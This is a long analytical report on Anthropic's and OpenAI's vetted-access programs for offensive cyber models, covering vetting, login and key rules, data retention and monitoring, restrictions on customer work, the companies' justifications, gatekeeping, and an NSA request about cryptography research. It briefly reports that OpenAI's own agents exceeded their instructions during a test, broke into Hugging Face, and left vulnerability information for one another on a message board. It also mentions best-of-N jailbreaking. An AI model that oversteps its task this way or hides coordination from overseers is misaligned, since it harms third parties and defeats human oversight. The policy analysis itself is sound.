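The three-person firm faces the hardest paperwork for its size. Anthropic requires two of its three testers to hold certifications, so losing one of those two could make it ineligible. It also needs a recent client document or reference, and confidentiality agreements may prevent it from sharing even a redacted report. Even with Red Team Access, it cannot use Claude for clients until Anthropic separately approves its service, which takes about another week.

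OpenAI has not published a minimum size, so a firm with three employees might have a better chance there. But OpenAI limits Daybreak to internal use and directs companies with customer-facing work to its partner program, whose named members include Accenture, IBM, Capgemini, EY, KPMG and PwC. The firm could reasonably doubt that it would get in, although OpenAI has not ruled out small firms.

The government review is where the interbank team's application to Anthropic is most likely to fail. The team can probably get written permission from the system's operator, but it cannot know what else the government wants to see. The uncertainty is greater if the team or the operator is outside the United States. The team also has to describe what Red Team Access does not allow, which would be difficult without having used it. Its best first step is probably to get Red Team Access and record the tasks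 Claude blocks.

OpenAI has not published a procedure for such teams. ITPro reported in June that OpenAI planned to work directly with eligible operators of critical infrastructure on tailored safeguards, so a large payment operator might negotiate its own arrangement. In many countries the central bank runs the main transfer system, and its team would presumably apply as a government body.

### What the checks can and cannot establish

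A passport and a selfie can show that a real, named person made the application, and a business registration shows that a company exists. These checks make it harder for someone to open many accounts under invented names, and they give the AI company a person to contact or ban. In *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, the market research firm Forrester expects the main benefits to be easier tracking of users and some deterrence.

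An applicant's track record is more informative, but much of the evidence measures skill rather than trustworthiness. An OSCP certificate shows that its holder can break into systems, which a competent criminal can also do. A client reference or an accreditation is better evidence because someone else has relied on the firm or examined it. A malicious applicant could still have a good record, particularly if they work for a government or intend to misuse the access only once.

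None of the checks reveals what an applicant intends. OpenAI tells organizations that its measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that they work alongside its other safeguards.

The checks also cannot show whether a particular attack is authorized. When in-house teams apply, Anthropic asks them to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, but most of the tests have not been planned at that point. Anthropic's published process does not require teams to submit the approval for each test.

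After approval, a tester can leave for another job, or a thief can take over an account. At Anthropic, an administrator can also add colleagues without a new application, though organizations in the upper tiers must confirm that they run background checks. Anthropic therefore vets the organization and the person who applies, but mostly relies on the organization to vet everyone else.

### Who has trouble qualifying

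Neither company states on its program pages how many applications it receives or rejects, so the number of legitimate defenders they turn away is unknown. The rules do show which applicants are likely to have trouble getting approved.

Neither company accepts individual applicants to its offensive tiers, which excludes freelance penetration testers. Anthropic also makes a new company wait until its registration is a year old unless it has a CVE credit or accreditation. Both rules make fake companies less useful to attackers, but they also favor established firms, which can use the strongest tools while new competitors wait.

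Researchers who publish under a pseudonym may have difficulty using their past work as evidence, because the name on a bug bounty profile, for example, does not match the one on their passport. They might have to link the two publicly, which some would refuse to do because they have angered criminals or live under governments that punish security research.

The identity check also excludes people who have only a temporary paper ID, a group that may include some refugees. OpenAI's age limit excludes teenagers, some of whom are capable bug hunters. Forrester expects Anthropic to face privacy concerns, frustrated users and questions about whether its appeals process is fair.

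A firm that tests only confidential systems may have no public research, no client willing to be named and no report it can share. Anthropic's list includes accreditation, so such a firm could qualify that way, but getting accredited takes time and money, which small firms have less of.

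## Account security, data retention and work for customers

Members must meet conditions for as long as they use either program. A thief who took over a member's account would get relaxed safeguards without being vetted, so both companies set rules for logins. They also monitor use to catch misuse by thieves or members. Both restrict work for customers because a member could otherwise pass its access on to people neither company has vetted.

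### Logins and API keys

Many account thefts begin with phishing, in which a fake login page collects the victim's password. A one-time code doesn't always help, because the victim may type it into the fake page too. Phishing-resistant login uses a passkey or hardware key that works only with the real site's address, so a fake page collects nothing an attacker can reuse.

Programs that call a model usually identify themselves with an API key, a secret string that works for anyone who copies it. A short-lived credential does the same job but soon expires, so a thief has little time to use it.

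As of early December 2026, Anthropic requires organizations to confirm that they have these controls:

| Tier | Login | API keys | Other controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Multi-factor; phishing-resistant from December 15 | Replaced at least every seven days; no static or long-lived keys from December 15 | None listed |
| Red Team Access | Phishing-resistant | Unclear: replaced every seven days, or turned off | Company-domain accounts, organization-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks |
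| Specialized Access | Phishing-resistant, with single sign-on | Unclear, as for Red Team Access | The Red Team controls, plus managed devices with malware protection |

With single sign-on, employees reach every service through one company login, so the company can cut off a departing employee by disabling that login. Outbound network controls presumably limit which outside systems a machine can contact, which would make it harder for malware, or an AI agent that has strayed from its task, to reach a third party's server.

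Anthropic's instructions conflict on API keys in the upper tiers. Applicants must confirm that they replace keys at least every seven days, but the setup steps for Claude Console require them to turn keys off. The seven-day rule may apply to the organization's other workspaces, and the ban only to the one with relaxed safeguards. The troubleshooting advice in *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* fits a ban, since it covers failed logins with single sign-on and temporary tokens but not with keys. In October, Anthropic referred members to another article, "CVP Security Requirements", for the details of each tier. A team should check that article before building anything that depends on a key.

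Anthropic recommends replacing keys with workload identity federation, described in *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). A program presents a signed token from a service where it already has an identity, such as GitHub Actions or the company's Amazon cloud account. Anthropic checks the token against rules the customer has set, then issues a credential that expires in minutes, according to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*. An audit log records every exchange. People working at a terminal can log in with a command instead, so an independent researcher should be able to keep using the API after December 15 without running an identity service.

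Anthropic enforces some of these rules through Claude Console, which keeps a workspace inactive until it meets the program's requirements, including the one on keys. For background checks and company devices, Anthropic seems to rely mainly on the organization's word. Organizations that joined the CVP before October keep their old security terms for the access they already had.

### OpenAI's physical keys and approved addresses

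OpenAI is stricter with individuals. It requires applicants to have a physical key that meets the FIDO2 login standard, and it gave existing members until October 1 to register one. Both groups must also turn on Advanced Account Security, a set of ChatGPT account protections that disables passwords, login codes sent by email or text message, and ordinary email recovery. OpenAI tightened recovery because an attacker who controls someone's email or phone number may try to use it to get into the account.

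The rule requires the passkey's secret to stay on a physical key, where nobody can copy it or sync it to another device, so a passkey on a phone or in a password manager does not qualify. OpenAI also checks the key's model during registration and currently rejects two models made by TrustKey.

These protections can also lock out the member. Someone who has lost every key can start recovery with a saved recovery code and must then wait 48 hours. OpenAI's support staff cannot bypass this process, and a member without recovery codes may lose the account permanently. Members who turn off Advanced Account Security can lose access to Daybreak. To regain it, they must repeat the identity check and apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

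Accounts managed by an employer cannot use Advanced Account Security. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a member who had joined in April with a work address says that, as a result, OpenAI's support staff suggested switching to a personal address to keep access. The member says they opened a new account and passed the identity check, but OpenAI then rejected the account.

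Organizations have separate rules. As of November, OpenAI required them to enforce single sign-on wherever they used Daybreak Red. By default, API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must also come from approved network addresses, so someone who stole an API key would have to send requests through the organization's own network. OpenAI's onboarding guide contains no login requirement for organizations that use only Blue.

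A solo researcher faces a stricter login rule at OpenAI, because Anthropic does not specify a physical key even after December 15. For a company in the lowest tier, Anthropic's published rules are stricter.

OpenAI has also tried to limit the damage an approved user's own AI agent could do. Login rules would not prevent such damage, because the user is authorized. SecurityBrief UK reported that the company was urging Daybreak members to run Codex in auto-review mode, which checks actions that need elevated permissions and can block those likely to be destructive.

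### What Anthropic keeps and who can read it

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one gets through. A filter that checks one request at a time may not detect anything unusual. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also spread over many sessions.

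Since June 9, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models for at least 30 days. As of November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six of these models: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Mythos and Fable.

CVP members accept data retention on every model in the program, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which are not on that list. A company with zero data retention (ZDR) can use those two models without any logs, but it normally has to give up ZDR to get relaxed safeguards on them. It can limit how much data is retained by keeping its CVP work in a separate workspace.

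Automated systems check the retained data. By default, no Anthropic employee can read it. If the systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Eligible organizations can also encrypt the data with keys they manage.

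Some organizations are exempt. If Anthropic lets a customer use its Fable or Mythos models with ZDR, the customer can also use all the CVP models with ZDR, but only for internal work. Anthropic or the cloud provider contacts eligible customers, and others can ask to be considered. Anthropic describes the exemption as temporary and may withdraw it. The real-time classifiers still run on exempt traffic.

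### Monitoring data that the customer stores

OpenAI previewed a different approach, Private Safety Processing, on August 19 in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The software looks for patterns across related requests, but the prompts and responses stay on infrastructure the customer controls. If it finds a risk, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only the category and severity. The customer can share more, for example to appeal a decision.

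Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan with Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. OpenAI made the same contrast without naming Anthropic, writing that some recent deployments had required customers to let the provider retain sensitive content.

Anthropic then announced something similar, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it developed with more than 100 customers, including large US banks, according to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud account, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software still analyzes the data, but it sends the flags to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. EFS is free, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage.

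It is unclear how widely EFS has been rolled out. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists it among the arrangements the company "now offers" for its API, but in early December the CVP page still described it as not yet generally available. Anthropic planned to introduce EFS in phases, so some customers probably have it already.

The main arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Where the data is | Who can review flagged content |
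|---|---|---|
| CVP, default | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| CVP with EFS (planned) | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses this | The customer's staff |
| Daybreak through the API, default | With OpenAI, for up to 30 days | OpenAI staff (inferred) |
| Daybreak with ZDR and Private Safety Processing | On infrastructure the customer controls | The customer's staff; OpenAI sees category and severity |

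OpenAI approves access to Daybreak and ZDR separately, and an organization has to request ZDR for the exact API account it will use. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI generally also requires projects with ZDR to set up Private Safety Processing. OpenAI offers ZDR to eligible API customers, so an individual who uses Daybreak Blue through a ChatGPT plan presumably cannot get it.

OpenAI's commitment to ZDR also has exceptions. In an undated developer guide, OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer after written notice. It can then store the content in encrypted form, normally without human review. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can instead keep content its classifiers have flagged and have staff read it.

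Both companies still use software to scan what the customer writes, but they differ in what the AI company learns afterward. OpenAI gets a limited signal for deciding whether to act against an account. Anthropic sends flags to the customer, and did not say in its announcement whether it also gets a copy. Sending flags to the customer should work well against a thief, because the customer wants to know about stolen credentials, and Anthropic says these are hard to detect without monitoring. It would work badly if a member organization were itself planning an attack, since it would be reviewing the evidence against itself.

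### Logs that describe unpatched flaws

Data retention poses a particular risk for security teams because their logs could help attackers. If the engineer from the earlier examples asks Claude to confirm a flaw in her company's server, the log may contain the flaw's location, a working exploit and a description of the surrounding network. Anyone who obtained the log before the company fixed the flaw could use it to break in. A store of such logs from many members would be an even more attractive target.

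Government access is a related worry. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" had become "adjacent concepts". A foreign company might reasonably hesitate to store descriptions of its weaknesses where a US authority could demand them.

Anthropic responds that few people can read the data, that it logs their access and that it deletes most of the data after 30 days. These measures reduce the risk, but they protect security work less well than other work. Automated systems are likely to flag requests for exploits, and Anthropic can keep flagged content for longer than 30 days. Many companies also take more than a month to fix a flaw, so a leak before the data is deleted could still help an attacker.

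EFS is better because it leaves the logs with the company whose flaws they record. FIS, which runs payment and banking systems and has tested them with Anthropic's models through Project Glasswing, welcomed EFS for this reason. In a statement Anthropic published, FIS said EFS would keep retained data in FIS's own account and send flags directly to FIS's security team. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing has the same advantage.

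Members can also leak such details by accident. OpenAI tells members who report a mistaken block not to send secrets or exploit targets to its support staff unless it specifically asks for them through an approved channel.

### Why the CVP is limited on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock lets customers of Amazon's cloud use models from several AI companies. As of early December, it did not support the human review of automated safety flags that the CVP requires by default. Anthropic therefore accepts Bedrock customers only if they have an exemption from data retention. Somewhat oddly, a bank without an exemption cannot join the CVP through Bedrock even if it is willing to let Anthropic keep and read its data.

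Anthropic plans to admit Bedrock customers that use EFS once it is available, because EFS does not depend on Anthropic's reviewers. Until then, customers without an exemption can use Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the retained data itself and offers all three tiers. Google's Agent Platform also supports all three tiers, but members there have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use.

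OpenAI has offered both Daybreak tiers on Bedrock since August, according to *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026). Customers still need OpenAI's approval. A Bedrock customer without a retention exemption can therefore get relaxed safeguards from OpenAI, but only on the two GPT-5.6 models, and cannot get them from Anthropic.

### Anthropic's rules for serving customers

A vetted company could undo much of the vetting by building an app that passes anyone's questions to the model. Anthropic therefore limits CVP access to a member's own code, products and infrastructure unless it approves something more. A company first has to join the program for internal use. It then applies separately for each service or product it wants to sell, and Anthropic sorts these into three categories:

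- In a managed service, the company's own staff use Claude to do security work for a customer. The customer gets finished work that the staff have reviewed, such as a report or patched code.
- In a constrained product, customers use a tool built on Claude, such as a scanner, but cannot direct the model or see its raw output.
- An unconstrained product is anything else, such as an assistant that customers can prompt.

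In October, Anthropic was accepting only managed services. By early December it was also accepting applications for constrained products, but only for Defense Access and only with data retention on. It was still not accepting unconstrained products.

The ban on raw output makes sense because the output may itself be dangerous. A customer who received a working exploit could use it elsewhere without prompting the model. A human reviewer can remove the exploit from a report and leave the advice on fixing the flaw.

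A company applying to offer a managed service must explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive. It must also name a security contact and a company officer who signs off, and accept the Cyber Defender Partner Addendum. In October, Anthropic also required six security commitments. Serving customers without approval violates the program's terms, and Anthropic can remove a company for it.

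In Claude Console, a company can keep customer work in a workspace that doesn't have CVP access. On a Team plan, the relaxed safeguards cover the whole organization, so the company must not serve customers from that account until Anthropic approves the service.

Data retention is a bigger problem for penetration testing firms because their logs contain flaws in their clients' systems. The exemption that allows CVP use with ZDR covers only internal work, so a firm would probably have to let Anthropic retain data from client work, which its contracts may not allow. Companies that helped design EFS told Anthropic that adding another data vendor meant notifying their own customers and updating contracts.

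### OpenAI's ban and its partner program

OpenAI does not allow any work for customers within Daybreak. Members may not resell their access, build it into a product or use it for customer-facing traffic. OpenAI said in November that members may test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorization. This probably covers cases such as a company checking a supplier's system for its own protection, with the supplier's consent. A firm that sells penetration tests needs a different route, because OpenAI does not count "externally offered security services" as internal use in its onboarding guide.

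That route is the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. OpenAI accepts two kinds of offering, which resemble Anthropic's first two categories. In a product integration, the partner builds the model into a tool that gives customers selected outputs. In a managed service, the partner's trained staff operate the model and the customer receives the result.

A company first fills in OpenAI's interest form. If OpenAI thinks the company's plans are a good fit, it discusses them with the company, and its engineers help to build and test the service, including the safeguards. OpenAI doesn't guarantee admission or a date. A small firm can therefore plan more easily with Anthropic, which publishes what it wants to see and aims to decide in about a week.

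Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reported that security and network companies such as CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos and Cloudflare would also use Daybreak models to protect their customers. In one example from OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, the security company Check Point uses OpenAI's cyber models to investigate how attackers could exploit known flaws and to create protections against them. In another, the security company Abnormal uses the models to investigate unusual behavior by people, software accounts and AI agents.

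Cisco is testing Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red in scanners that look for hidden threats in the add-ons AI agents use. This suggests OpenAI is willing to consider products built on its more permissive tier, whereas Anthropic limits constrained products to Defense Access.

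## How each company justifies restricting access

Anthropic and OpenAI largely agree on the case for vetted access. Both argue that attackers and defenders use the same skills, that attackers will soon have very capable AI models, and that defenders should have them first. Anthropic has written more about the danger of releasing a model before its safeguards are ready, while OpenAI has written more about the danger of leaving defenders without a capable model.

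### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic made its case in a series of announcements between April and October 2026. Put together, the argument has roughly these steps:

1. Cybersecurity is "inherently dual use", as Anthropic put it in October.
2. Releasing a Mythos-class model to everyone would require safeguards that are both strong and precise. In early June, Anthropic knew of no developer that had them.
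3. Other developers will soon catch up. On June 2, Anthropic expected many of them to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and warned that they could release them without safeguards.
4. Until then, defenders can fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. The organizations behind the most critical software should start.
5. Everyone else gets models with conservative blocks, and Anthropic widens access as its safeguards and vetting improve.

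The third step makes this an argument for temporary restrictions. In June, Anthropic forecast that comparable models would arrive between December 2026 and June 2027. Once attackers can get such a model elsewhere, Anthropic's blocks will stop fewer attacks but will inconvenience defenders as much as before. Freely available models have already weakened the case for restrictions somewhat.

The fourth step depends on how quickly defenders can fix flaws, because a head start is worth much less if the flaws are still there when it ends. Anthropic wrote in June that the main difficulty had shifted from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. On October 8, it acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

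Anthropic has responded by spending more on repairs. In August it set up a $35 million fund, paid in Claude credits, for organizations that help open-source maintainers secure their software. In October it began offering open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models.

Anthropic chose the first organizations to get access to Mythos by how much harm an attack on their code could do. This makes sense for flaws in widely shared software, because one repair by a vendor can protect all its customers. The approach helps less with weaknesses inside a single organization, such as a badly configured server at a small hospital. The hospital has to find that problem itself, and in April it had no way to apply for access.

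On August 21, Anthropic added a distinction between using a model directly and receiving only its output. It argued that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model toward harmful work. Someone who receives only a security alert or a suggested patch can't do that. Anthropic could therefore help more of these organizations by putting Mythos 5 into security products before it was ready to let most customers prompt the model. Some risk remains, since an attacker can study a patch to work out which flaw it repairs.

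### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI bases its argument on the number and variety of defenders. In April, it wrote that advanced capabilities "should reach defenders broadly, but access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". It noted that many organizations have no round-the-clock security team. It gave some of its first grants to Socket and Semgrep, which work on software supply chain security, and to the research firms Calif and Trail of Bits.

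The first members were less varied than this suggests. Of the 17 organizations OpenAI listed that day, eight were large banks or investment firms, and most of the others were established technology or security companies.

By August, OpenAI's argument had become more urgent. OpenAI predicted that attackers would use AI at unprecedented speed and scale, sometimes with no human involved, and said defenders had a "narrowing window to prepare". It concluded that it should give its models to "trusted defenders everywhere" before that happened.

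OpenAI acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks but considered "democratizing access" for defenders important enough to accept them. It listed five controls: identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses, and legal attestations, in which members formally confirm, for example, that they are authorized to do the work.

OpenAI uses these controls instead of refusing everyone. If the engineer from the earlier examples asks for an exploit, her request looks the same as an attacker's. But OpenAI knows who she is, has her written confirmation that the work is authorized, and can cut her off if monitoring shows that it isn't. This should deter people who have a career or a company to lose, though it will do less to deter a foreign intelligence officer using someone else's name.

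Anthropic relies on identity too. The security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes how Claude's safeguards blocked a researcher in the morning and the original Cyber Verification Program approved the same researcher that afternoon. The newsletter calls the system "capability-blind at first contact" and "identity-aware after verification".

One risk OpenAI named in August is that an AI agent can exceed its instructions, even when an honest person gives them. Vetting customers could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, for example, because OpenAI's own agents carried it out during a test. According to Axios, two OpenAI employees later said the agents had set up a message board where they left information about vulnerabilities.

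In its November announcement of GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI addresses this risk by describing a model that finds and validates exploitable flaws "while staying within the scope that researchers set". OpenAI thus now justifies giving the model to defenders partly by how the model itself behaves, in addition to the checks on people.

### Whether the practice matches the wording

By late 2026, a lone researcher could get more from Anthropic's strongest general-purpose model than from OpenAI's, though the companies' wording might suggest the opposite. Anthropic gives approved individuals Mythos 5.2 in its lowest tier, while OpenAI's Blue members get the same safeguards as the public on Astra. Blue members do get fewer refusals on some other OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In OpenAI's August test, Blue barely changed how often GPT-5.6 Sol answered advanced requests.

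OpenAI's claim to broad access is stronger when measured by membership. In September it reported 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces, about ten times the number of organizations in Glasswing after its June expansion. Anthropic's lowest tier also withholds exploit development, so an individual with Mythos still cannot use all of the model's capabilities. Anthropic has not published completion rates by tier that would show how much an individual gains.

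The difference is probably partly technical, because Anthropic can adjust its classifiers, while OpenAI has usually had to train another version of the model. In late November, OpenAI was still working to extend Astra's advanced capabilities to Blue, so the gap may be due more to an unfinished rollout than to a decision to favor large organizations.

Both companies' positions changed considerably in eight months:

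| Period in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| April | Gave Mythos Preview only to organizations it selected | Planned broad access through identity checks, but kept GPT-5.4-Cyber for a smaller vetted group |
| June | Called existing safeguards inadequate for general release, then released Fable 5 with wide blocks | Released the full GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved defenders and announced partnerships with governments |
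| August | Began offering the results of Mythos 5 without direct access | Let individuals and organizations apply for both tiers, while delaying Astra |
| October to December | Opened Mythos models to all CVP tiers, including individuals | Accepted only organizations for Red, and gave Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on Astra |

Anthropic moved from choosing members itself to publishing criteria and inviting applications. This was consistent with its description of Glasswing in April as "a starting point". OpenAI widened access to its program but became more selective about who could use its most permissive models. Its models had also become more dangerous since April, which justified stronger safeguards under the principle it stated that month.

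There is little good evidence of what the companies' leaders thought of each other's approach. AppSec Santa quotes a TechCrunch headline, "After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too," which does not name a speaker. The newsletter treats the headline as evidence that OpenAI tightened access to GPT-5.4-Cyber on April 30, but OpenAI had limited that model to vetted users since introducing it two weeks earlier. The headline may instead refer to GPT-5.5-Cyber, whose limited preview began on May 7.

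OpenAI's clearest criticism in its own publications is its August remark about data retention, which did not name Anthropic. Eight days later, both companies signed the same open letter.

### The August open letter

More than 100 companies and organizations signed the letter, which OpenAI published on its website on August 27. *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense* (Otto, 2026) names Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Visa and Mastercard among them. The signatories described a "defenders' window" in which organizations could use AI to fix old weaknesses before AI-enabled attacks became more common and more complex.

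Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reported that they expected such attacks to increase within months. Many of the weaknesses they listed are old ones: unpatched software, weak logins, excessive permissions, and misconfigured systems. A company can fix most of these without access to a restricted model.

The signatories made different requests of each group:

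- All organizations should make security an immediate priority for their leaders and fix their most dangerous weaknesses.
- Security companies should test defenses against frontier AI and make AI-powered defense available to operators of critical infrastructure.
- Governments should coordinate across borders, pay for the protection of essential services that cannot afford it, and impose costs on attackers.
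- Frontier AI companies should provide "responsible model access", funding, training and support. They should also make sure that people can trace what autonomous AI systems do and hold someone accountable for it.

The request for traceable agents was awkward for OpenAI because the company had published a report the day before acknowledging that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face break-in.

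The phrase "responsible model access" fits both companies' programs. The letter's signatories agreed that AI companies should help defenders quickly, but Otto's account includes no common standard for who qualifies or which tasks a defender may do. A researcher whom one company rejects could not use the letter to argue that the other should accept them.

### Commercial interests

Many of the signatories would profit from the surge in defense spending they called for. Palo Alto Networks, for example, sells security products and has access to both companies' restricted models. Sam Rubin, one of its senior vice presidents, told Otto's publication that AI was causing "a generational shift in cybersecurity". The company based its concern on relevant evidence, namely its own tests of frontier models and attacks that used commercially available AI tools.

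In June, Axios argued that selective access gave AI companies "the best of both worlds" because they could make money from dangerous capabilities while keeping them away from criminals, at a time when the companies were considering going public. Scarcity can also make a product more attractive, and organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

The companies can reply that restrictions cost them sales. A customer whose request is blocked may take the work to a competitor, and Anthropic could probably have earned more from Mythos in April by selling it to everyone. The companies have also promised large subsidies, including OpenAI's $1 billion program and Anthropic's $100 million in credits for Glasswing. But credits cost the seller less than cash, and they bring in organizations that may become paying customers.

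OpenAI's handling of Astra is mixed evidence. Holding back part of the model's development was presumably expensive, but OpenAI still released it to the public within a month of announcing the problem. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) presented the company as releasing the model despite its own warning, and the headline linked the decision to the "years of research and big bets" behind Astra. OpenAI defends the release by saying it had strengthened the safeguards by then.

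A commercial motive would not make the security argument wrong, but it gives outsiders a reason to want evidence that the companies restrict access where the risk is greatest, not just where customers will pay most.

### Private companies as gatekeepers

The companies' power over access would be a concern even if they made no money from it. Axios pointed out that security companies used to gain an advantage from their talent, data and infrastructure, and now also gain one from access to models. If Anthropic approves one testing firm and rejects its rival, the approved firm can offer faster or more thorough work. A firm rejected by mistake could therefore lose customers.

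Anthropic and OpenAI also sell their own security tools, Claude Security and Codex Security, which scan code for flaws as many security vendors' products do. The two companies could in principle use their access programs to hold back competitors. They have admitted large vendors such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which suggests that they value these vendors more as partners and customers than they worry about them as competitors. A small startup with a competing scanner would have less to offer them.

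Members still depend on the companies' judgment after approval. Under the rules in force in early December, Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Its instructions for rejected applicants do not mention an outside body that could overturn a decision.

The companies can fairly reply that someone has to decide who gets access, and they are the ones who can see how people use their models. They can also act within minutes when an account looks dangerous, which a court or regulator could not. Giving everyone the same access would either help attackers or block defenders.

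That reply justifies letting a company suspend an account quickly, but it is a weaker reason for letting the company decide alone who counts as a defender. Anthropic already relies partly on others' judgment when it accepts an accreditation such as CREST as proof that a testing firm is genuine. The companies could go further and agree on what evidence they will all accept, so that a firm would not have to persuade each of them separately.

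### Cryptography and the NSA's request

In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, the companies defended a much stricter form of secrecy. They said researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps information such as passwords and bank payments unreadable to outsiders. The weaknesses have always existed because they are in the underlying mathematics.

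The companies wrote that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. The findings also do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. These newer standards use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

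They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They also said they were making it harder for anyone to use their models, including in-house ones, to devise attacks on common encryption methods, but did not say whether CVP or Daybreak members would be exempt.

This differs from how both companies treat ordinary software flaws. A software maker usually needs to know where a flaw is to fix it, so a model that can find and demonstrate the flaw helps defenders. But an organization can switch to post-quantum cryptography without knowing how anyone would attack its current cryptography, so keeping the attack secret harms defenders much less.

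The companies themselves wrote that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", but while the methods remain secret, independent cryptographers cannot check how serious the weaknesses are or whether other systems share them.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, reportedly wanted to go further. It had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and confine future work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. This account comes from *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes a New York Times story based on unnamed sources. As of December 4, neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request.

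Two days later, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had asked the labs to pause and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Google had also told the government about faster progress than expected, though to a lesser extent. The labs had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

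The joint statement cites cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. It does not mention a pause. Citing this argument looks like a public case against the NSA's request, but it does not show what either company did in private.

Anthropic and OpenAI make a similar argument for their access programs. Both expect attackers to obtain the capabilities anyway, and conclude that the work should continue and that they should control who sees the results. The NSA apparently agreed that the companies should control who sees the results, but not that the work should continue.

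### Whether government involvement favors the United States

VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" but considered the government's approach to the encryption problem sensible. Government involvement partly addresses the objection to private gatekeeping, because elected officials are ultimately responsible for the agency. But a secret review gives applicants no better way to challenge a decision, and foreign applicants did not elect those officials.

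The strongest evidence of favoritism is the June export order, which barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and led Anthropic to turn both off worldwide. When the Commerce Department partly relaxed the order, its spokesman Benno Kass said officials had worked "to ensure America remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security", Fortune reported. National advantage was one of the government's stated aims, and the first organizations to regain Mythos 5 were in the United States.

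The order hurt American defenders as well. More than 100 security experts and executives petitioned the government to ease it, according to OffSeq's *Cybersecurity Executives Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic AI*. They argued that it could hinder US defense more than it hindered adversaries, because similar capabilities existed in other countries. If they were right, their reasoning also weakens the case for the companies' own blocks.

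The companies can point to members abroad. Glasswing includes foreign organizations, including NATO according to SiliconANGLE, and OpenAI has partnerships with foreign governments. Anthropic describes a joint review with the US government only for the CVP's Specialized Access, so a French hospital or a Japanese researcher can apply for Defense Access without one.

The objection is harder to answer for teams that do need the top tier. A European team that tests interbank transfer systems has to satisfy the US government before it can use Claude's most permissive safeguards, even if its own central bank has authorized the tests. An American team faces the same review but does not depend on a foreign government for tools to protect its country's banks.

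## What the programs have achieved and what they cannot prevent

Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 between April and October. Anthropic released both figures when it merged Glasswing into the CVP. More than 33,000 of the flaws, about a quarter of the total, had so far received a high or critical rating, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal.

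### What the October figures count

The figure of 129,000 comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, so Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, which would mean well over 600,000 vulnerabilities. Reuters did not report how many partners answered or how Anthropic arrived at the multiple. The estimate could be too high if the partners who answered were the ones who used Mythos most. On the other hand, the count stops in July, and the partners kept their access after that.

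The term "verified" is clearest for Anthropic's own scans, where it probably means that someone at an outside security firm reproduced the problem and judged it to be a real bug. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published two days after the merger, reported more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Reviewers were confirming roughly nine in ten at the time, which implies about 5,500 confirmed flaws.

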